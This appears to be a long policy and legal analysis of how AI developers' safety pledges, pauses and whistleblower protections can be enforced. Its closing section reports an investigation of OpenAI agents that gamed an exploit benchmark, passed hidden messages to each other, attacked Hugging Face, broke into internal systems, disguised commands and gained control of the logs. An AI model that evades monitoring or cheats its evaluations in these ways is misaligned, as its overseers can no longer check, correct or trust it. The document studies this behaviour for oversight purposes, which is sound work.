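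The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee the right to approve the business's safety practices. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot serve as a director of the business, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

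The committee had a similar power before the restructuring. When Kolter became its chair in 2024, The Decoder reported that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". OpenAI is now obliged to two attorneys general to maintain this arrangement, and must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's work covered "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, not just threats to human survival.

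It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. It oversees safety practices in both "development and deployment", so it could plausibly refuse to let a dangerous run continue. But the memorandum specifically mentions only halting a release. The contract between the foundation and the business would probably settle the point, but OpenAI has published neither it nor the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

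OpenAI also agreed that the business would publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains one of the company's oldest promises to stop. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that this promise isn't in the business's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the business legally. California could argue that ignoring the Charter would break the memorandum, which describes the Charter as the principles the business "will use". A judge would then have to decide which rival shares OpenAI's values and how close it is to AGI.

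Delaware obtained very similar commitments. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them here as "all of humanity".

### What California could take to court

The memorandum is a much better basis for a lawsuit than Altman's call for slower progress. It names both parties, and California gave something in return by agreeing not to object. It ends only if both parties consent in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum does not define a breach, give OpenAI a deadline to fix one, or specify a penalty.

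Some breaches would be obvious to anyone. For example, OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and it had one year to appoint a second director who sits only on the foundation's board.

A breach of the mission-only rule would be much harder to prove. If the directors approved a risky model two weeks before a rival's launch, for example, the attorney general would need minutes, messages or a witness to show that they had considered the sales they might lose by waiting.

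The committee might not breach the memorandum by deciding not to halt a dangerous model, because the memorandum allows it to order a halt but doesn't require it to. The attorney general would probably have to argue under charity law that the foundation's directors had failed in their duties of loyalty and care. Courts tend to defer to directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, so the committee's records and its members' business ties would be important.

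If California won, a judge could order OpenAI to keep its promises, such as by appointing the missing director or restoring a power it had taken from the committee. Damages would make little sense, because the state would not have lost money. A judge would be more reluctant to halt a particular model, but might do so if the committee had already demanded a halt and the business had ignored it. The memorandum is not a consent decree, so OpenAI would be in contempt of court only if it disobeyed an order that California had first sued to obtain.

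There is also some doubt about whom to sue. The foundation is the only OpenAI entity named as a party, although many of the promises concern what the business will do. If the business defied the committee, California could sue the foundation for failing to control it. California might also depend on the foundation to enforce its unpublished contract with the business.

Private citizens probably can't enforce the memorandum. California's attorney general can let a private person bring a charity case in the state's name, as a "relator". According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), Musk applied for that status and the attorney general refused. The public therefore depends on two elected officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to act. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit" in Delaware Public Media's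 *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*.

The attorneys general can act only on what they know. The notice that OpenAI owes California mostly concerns its corporate structure:

| Event | What OpenAI must tell California |
|---|---|
| Change of control or mission, weaker foundation voting rights, or a headquarters leaving the state | Written notice at least 21 days before the foundation consents |
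| Material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no set number of days |
| The contract giving the committee its right of approval, and material amendments to it | A copy, promptly |
| General operations and progress towards the mission | Timely information for regular meetings, quarterly with senior executives and twice a year with foundation directors |
| A model's escape, the start or end of a pause, or a change to the Preparedness Framework | No specific duty |

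The last row shows the most serious gap for anyone trying to enforce a pause. Jennings told the same broadcaster that she expected the board's safety expert to report any issues immediately. That may happen, but California's memorandum doesn't require it. Executives may also discuss an incident at their next quarterly meeting, which could be up to three months later.

### The first year

The fullest check on the agreements is a September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. Staff of two advocacy groups wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but it marks each provision separately and gives OpenAI credit where they found evidence.

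The coalition rated 5 of the 20 provisions as compliant and presumed compliance with another 8, often because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated 3 as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the resources that the business must give the foundation, and the requirement that most directors of the business be independent. It found that OpenAI had partly complied with a promise to reduce risks to teenagers. It could not reach a verdict on the other 3, which included the annual report and the second foundation-only director.

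The strongest criticism is about resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help them oversee the business. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so the remark may reveal less than it seems to. But a committee that has to rely on the business's staff will find it hard to challenge what those staff say.

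The evidence on the mission-only rule is weaker. The coalition argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that this casts doubt on whether OpenAI was putting the mission first. But careless people can cause an avoidable accident without thinking about profit. To show a breach, the attorney general would need to know which directors, if any, had considered the tests and what they took into account.

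How many directors count as independent depends partly on who defines independence. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, but the coalition counted six of the foundation's ten directors, including him, as having commercial ties to the company or its market. Two of the six run banks that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets the business's board decide whether such a relationship compromises a director's judgment.

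On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation filled the missing seat by appointing Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, to its board and to the committee. He can attend meetings of the business's board but has no vote there. The foundation said that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" made its governance stronger, and that the two attorneys general had helped to strengthen it.

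In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, says that OpenAI had done the bare minimum. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they must still switch between a duty to the charity and a duty to a business with investors.

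The foundation has a financial interest in speed as well. Its stake in the business is worth nearly $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the business's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

### Did the committee order any of the 2026 pauses?

The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the power works in ordinary conditions, but without the names of the models or the length of the delays, we can't tell how much the delays burdened OpenAI.

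All of those delays came before the summer. The committee is not known to have ordered the pauses in August or September, or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that OpenAI's managers explained publicly. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee had the final say on Astra's release, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. Under the guidelines OpenAI published at the end of September, three senior employees, rather than the committee, approve each training run.

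The weeks before the attack are more troubling. OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board on 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. The committee could have stepped in at any of these points if it knew what was happening. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the public does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings.

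The committee may also be the only body able to insist on OpenAI's strictest stopping rule. If a model reaches the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has suitable safeguards. The coalition didn't find this rule in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53, so California might have no claim under that law if OpenAI broke the rule.

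To add a good claim under the memorandum to its November lawsuit, California would probably need to know what the committee was told.

### What an ordinary public benefit corporation owes outsiders

The agreements matter because public benefit status alone gives outsiders very little legal recourse. Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. But directors owe no duty to people simply because they have an interest in that benefit, so a mention of humanity in the company's charter does not give someone who fears a dangerous model the right to sue.

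Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake would be worth roughly $17 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. An initial public offering would therefore allow many more people to sue, although most of them would have bought the shares to make money.

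Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue would probably lose. The law protects a director's decision if it was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A decision to keep training a model while rivals did the same would rarely fail that test.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has never been a charity, so it had no restructuring for an attorney general to approve, and it made no comparable promises to one.

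Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, a power designed to grow to cover a majority of the board. The trust also receives notice of certain major corporate actions. Christiano was one of its first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

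Anthropic's trustees may be more independent than OpenAI's committee, since none of them sits on the company's board. But they cannot order a halt themselves. If Anthropic were about to restart a dangerous training run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the new directors would still have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI's committee has more direct power, and the directors of OpenAI's business have a stricter duty on safety questions.

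The public can't enforce the trust either. The trust exists for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries, and its rules let Anthropic enforce it, as well as groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees failed to act against reckless management, the right to complain would belong to that management and the company's investors.

Shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but its public description gave no percentages. In 2024 Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had assessed the White House commitments, objected that outsiders could not tell how easily investors could override the trust. Anthropic defended the arrangement as experimental and said it needed a way to correct mistakes. That is reasonable for a new institution,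 but it gives investors final control over the trust. By comparison, OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it weakens the foundation's voting rights.

The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, so this doesn't prove they were powerless, but it does show that having an independent body doesn't guarantee a company will keep its promise.

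### November 2023

People who argue against relying on a board usually point to what happened when OpenAI's board used its greatest power. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors controlled the business through the charity and owed no duties to investors, so on paper they were in a stronger position than any other board discussed here.

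Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least that month.

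A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their authority but had not removed Altman over product safety or the pace of development, so the crisis did not test a safety veto. One of the directors, Helen Toner, has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors explained so little at the time that employees had few reasons to support them. A committee that delays one model for a month and publishes its reasons asks staff and investors to accept much less than the loss of their chief executive.

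Investors also seem to have thought the charity's control mattered. OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of it, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. OpenAI was arguing for the restructuring, so it had an incentive to exaggerate. But if the claim is even partly true, it explains why a board would hesitate to use its powers when the company needs money.

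Other investors have since gained the power to help remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, although they can't remove more than a third of the directors in any 12-month period. These investors have no vote on the foundation's board, so they can't directly remove members of the committee.

The best argument for an internal veto is speed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, but California served its subpoena more than two months after the attack and sued four months after it. A committee can order a halt the same day, without proving a breach to a judge.

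That advantage depends on the committee knowing that something is wrong. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and it had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on the tests. The directors would have needed their own staff and a rule that someone must tell them immediately when a model escapes, because a stronger veto would not have helped directors who knew nothing about the attack. If the attorneys general received the same alert, they could ask within days why the committee had not ordered a stop.

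## Protection for employees who report broken promises

When a developer breaks a safety promise, its own staff usually know first, and sometimes nobody else ever finds out. Engineers restarted OpenAI's training on 1 October 2026, but the public learned of it 22 days later. A skipped test is even easier to hide, because the finished model looks the same to outsiders whether or not the test was run.

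Two OpenAI employees also warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If California's attorney general had received the same warning, he could have asked for the monitoring records before the attack instead of after it.

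An employee who takes such a warning to an official may lose her job and her shares, and her employer may sue her for revealing secrets. Whistleblower laws limit these risks, but each protects only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients.

### Who may report what, and to whom

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
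|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learned of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
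| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A security vulnerability, a violation of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Federal officials, Congress, or managers inside the company |
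| Retaliation | Punishing a protected report, or using a contract or policy to prevent one | Dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, threats and similar treatment | Dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment and similar treatment |
| Remedy | Temporary court orders and legal fees, with lost pay available under older state law | Compensation and temporary relief under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

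SB 53 protects some reports of broken promises even when nobody is in immediate danger. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reasonably believes her company has broken a pause rule in its framework can report a violation of the law, and she is protected even if she is mistaken. If the promise appeared only in a chief executive's essay, she would need to show that breaking it created a catastrophic risk or that the company had misled the public about one.

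SB 53's main weakness is its definition of a covered employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster may be the first to notice that a paused training run has restarted, but she may not be covered if managing safety risks isn't part of her job.

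California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of state or federal law, either to the government or to someone at work with power to act. The cluster engineer could therefore report a breach of SB 53, or a false public claim that training had stopped. But these laws don't protect her, or any other employee outside SB 53's definition, for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

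SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than many employment claims. The employee need only show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it was not the main one. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Such reports could have helped OpenAI's safety committee in the spring, if they had arrived in time.

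The EU directive protects disclosures to the widest range of recipients. An employee can go public if she has told the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. She can also go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. If the company then fires her, a court must presume that it was retaliating unless the company proves otherwise. She may also disclose trade secrets if necessary to reveal the breach.

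But the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, and a pause promised only in a blog post isn't EU law. The AI Act's exclusion for research on unreleased models narrows the protection further. If OpenAI fired a researcher in San Francisco, she would probably struggle to use European employment protections, even if her report concerned a model sold in Europe.

The federal bill would protect employees who report dangers that are not yet illegal, since it covers a company's failure to respond properly to a specific threat to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress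 ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that Congress should expand the federal proposals first. Its best argument for a strong law is that retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

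### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR's review of the attack.

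The dispute began over a different issue, whether models would keep writing out their reasoning. Many current models do this before they answer, and investigators had used the written reasoning to work out what the agents had done to Hugging Face. The three researchers worried that new designs would let models reason for longer without writing it down. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build such models. On 1 September, *The Information* reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

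OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Journal's fuller account, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

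OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed their dismissals in a letter, but OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". They also said that OpenAI does not fire anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal, which OpenAI had not approved, was not the only reason for the firings.

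The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and contact with independent safety organisations was a normal part of their work. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the August proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The Information*.

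Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for the firing unclear.

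In their letter of 8 October, the three said they had been in contact with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak later said colleagues had told him they were frightened of talking to outside groups or raising safety concerns.

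The firings could have that chilling effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because staff who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid outside evaluators altogether. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the company could not give the researchers its reasons in writing. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly if it had specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

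### Would SB 53 protect them?

Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, since investigating how agents escaped and attacked another company seems to count as assessing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Wang worked on the safety team too, but whether she was covered depends on her duties. This assumes that California law governed their employment, which is not stated in the reports.

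It is less certain that the researchers were reporting a danger SB 53 covers. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, so a warning that OpenAI could no longer monitor a particular model might qualify. A general worry about future designs might be too remote to count as a "specific and substantial danger". The researchers would have a better argument if they had reported that OpenAI wasn't doing the monitoring its framework required, because that failure would itself violate SB 53.

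The statute protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, so it doesn't cover disclosures to private safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, but that didn't make METR's staff OpenAI employees. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says he knows of no law that protects this kind of disclosure, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

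Nolan concluded that the three likely would not qualify as whistleblowers. That seems right for anything they told Greenblatt, but they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI. Korbak says he warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents, and he believes it fired him for doing so. Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. If those conversations covered a qualifying danger and reached someone with authority over the employees or power to investigate, SB 53 could protect the employees even if it does not cover the Signal chats.

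A claim would then depend on why OpenAI fired the researchers. The timing helps the company, because the investigation followed a damaging leak rather than an internal complaint. The lack of written reasons helps the researchers. The missing messages might help them too, because if a court found that protected complaints had contributed to the firings, OpenAI would have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. If the court found that the complaints had played no part, the researchers would lose under SB 53 even if OpenAI had treated them unfairly.

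Nobody outside the dispute knows exactly what the researchers told Greenblatt, which policies they allegedly broke, or whether OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal the same way. A court could demand the investigation file and question the managers who made the decision.

No lawsuit by the three had become public as of the latest reports. They still have time, because California generally gives employees a year to complain to its Labor Commissioner and up to three years to sue over retaliation. The November complaint from the California Attorney General's Office does not rely on employee protections.

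In a similar dispute, a former xAI engineer alleges in court that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks from its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His case could show how California's courts treat safety complaints at an AI company, though it may depend on different facts and statutes.

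The main political inquiry into the OpenAI firings is the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, which asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared and with whom, and to promise not to fire anyone who shares safety information. The lawmakers requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but no reply was public as of the latest reports. Their party did not control the House, so they could not compel OpenAI to answer. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, and their plans for the new Congress include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, their committees will be able to subpoena the answers.

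### Contracts and shares

A company can discourage whistleblowing without firing anyone. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down and apologised that May, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had given him little protection.

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that June. They asked companies to let staff raise risks internally and publicly without fear of retaliation, as reported in The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The signatories accepted that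 companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

Dropping a ban on criticism solves only part of the problem. Employees usually also sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover almost anything they learn at work. For example, an employee may learn from a confidential dashboard that a paused run has restarted. She may also hold shares that are hard to sell without the company's permission, and she may lose shares she has not yet earned if she leaves early or loses her job. She can see what she could lose by reporting even if the company never threatens her.

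SB 53 stops a developer from using a contract to block a covered employee's protected report, and a 2016 federal law gives broader protection to employees who disclose trade secrets. An employee is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither statute lets her give the same information to a journalist or a private safety group.

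Securities law can also offset the financial risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee whose report led to a settlement as large as Boeing's $200 million could receive $20 million to $60 million, at least ten times the equity Kokotajlo risked. But the SEC would need a case that the company misled investors, so she would receive nothing for reporting a broken promise to pause if investors knew about the breach or it did not matter to them.

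### Secrets worth keeping

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its model designs. A rival that learned how to build a more capable model could save months of research, and a foreign government might use the design for military purposes. In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Employees had warned for years that too many people could see technical details of projects they did not work on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate systems with strict access controls.

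Secrecy can also improve safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called *The Information*'s report on Astra "confused", but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak that revealed how to build one could speed up the race that the fired researchers wanted to prevent. A law that protected every disclosure to every outside group would make such leaks harder to stop, including any by well-meaning people who are careless with secrets.

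But much of the information an enforcer needs would not teach a competitor how to build the model. To report a broken pause, an employee could say which run restarted, when, and who approved it. At OpenAI she might only need to give the task's Control Room identifier, and an official with legal power could then demand the log.

### A secure route to the government

The researchers' concern was harder to report safely because it was about the design itself. The most practical answer is a secure government office with technical staff who can understand such reports and a legal duty to keep them confidential. An employee could tell the office that a new model was hard to monitor, and the office could examine the design without publishing it.

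Some protections and channels for employees' reports already exist. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law and lets those employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The European Commission opened an encrypted, anonymous channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025. A US Senate bill on insider threats would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill covers reports from companies, but an office able to receive details of espionage and stolen model weights could also receive employees' warnings.

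Such an office should accept reports from any worker, including contractors, about breaches of published safety commitments as well as of the law. Otherwise a cluster engineer who saw a secret restart might have to work out whether it was illegal before she could safely report it. False or trivial reports would take up some of the company's time, which is a real objection to a broad rule. Requiring reasonable grounds, as SB 53 and the EU directive already do, should keep that burden manageable.

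Protection could extend to disclosures made to outside assessors whom the company has appointed and bound to confidentiality. This would be much narrower than protecting disclosures to any safety group, so it would meet part of Bullock's objection. The limits would still need careful drafting. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, but Balesni was talking to him about a proposal on model design. A rule protecting conversations about the log analysis might not protect that one.

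If an employee told an outside assessor about a broken promise, the public might still not hear about it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that under the terms for OpenAI's November pilot, Apollo Research cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees would therefore still need a direct route to an official.

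The government could also ignore a report, especially if it wants the company to move faster. The EU allows employees to go public when the authorities fail to act, and an American law could do the same for everything except the technical details of a design. Requiring companies to give safety staff written reasons for dismissal within a few days would also help. A company could still fire someone who leaked secrets, but a court would have an explanation to test.

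From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual, anonymised summary of reports from covered employees under SB 53. The summaries will give some evidence of whether employees trust the existing reporting route.

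## Outside assessors and incident disclosure

An employee's report that a company has restarted a paused training run is an allegation until someone checks it. Officials can demand the company's records, but they may need technical help to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same computers. Outside assessors could provide that help if the company gives them enough access and lets them publish their findings.

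### What would confirm a pause

An assessor would first need a complete list of the training runs in progress just before the pause. Nobody can check OpenAI's claim to have paused "certain frontier training" without knowing which runs the pause covered. The company's Control Room system could supply the list if every run goes through it.

The assessor would also need to know what the developer's chips did during the pause. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips announces an 11-day pause, during which the chips could run for a total of 26.4 million hours. If its logs record 20 million hours of permitted work and 2 million idle hours, the developer would have to explain the remaining 4.4 million. It could also have moved a paused run to rented chips, so the assessor should ask its cloud suppliers for their bills, which don't depend on the developer's own logs.

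If the company says it has added safeguards, the assessor has to test them, ideally by repeating the attack that worked before. She also needs the record of the restart, showing who approved it, what evidence they had and whether anyone objected.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models, which answers none of these questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its usual restrictions and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR could measure the model's capabilities, but could not determine what else OpenAI was training that month. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post about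 the results.

Outside assessors cannot always confirm that a developer has fixed a problem with a finished model. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

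### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

In August, METR published the most detailed outside investigation of a developer so far. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

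OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

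The investigators' report explains the attack far better than OpenAI's first announcement did, but OpenAI had limited what they could examine. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The report therefore can't settle California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warnings, or show whether the repairs worked. Some of OpenAI's training was apparently paused during the August visits, but checking this was not part of the investigators' job.

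OpenAI also chose the evidence for the first two visits, when Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back to study a second set of nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler search. They learned only on that third visit that a name they had taken for a phase of the agents' project belonged to an agent. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but an assessor checking a pause should be able to see the rest of the records without an invitation.

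The records may have been unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, although the investigators found only small experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. A log of a paused run would likewise prove little if staff or models could have edited it. In October METR urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

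The three people also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to reflect the agents' point of view. In one case it described an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent was being deceptive.

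OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model behind most of the attack, along with some figures. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust them on this, but the investigators could have said so if they had disagreed with the removals.

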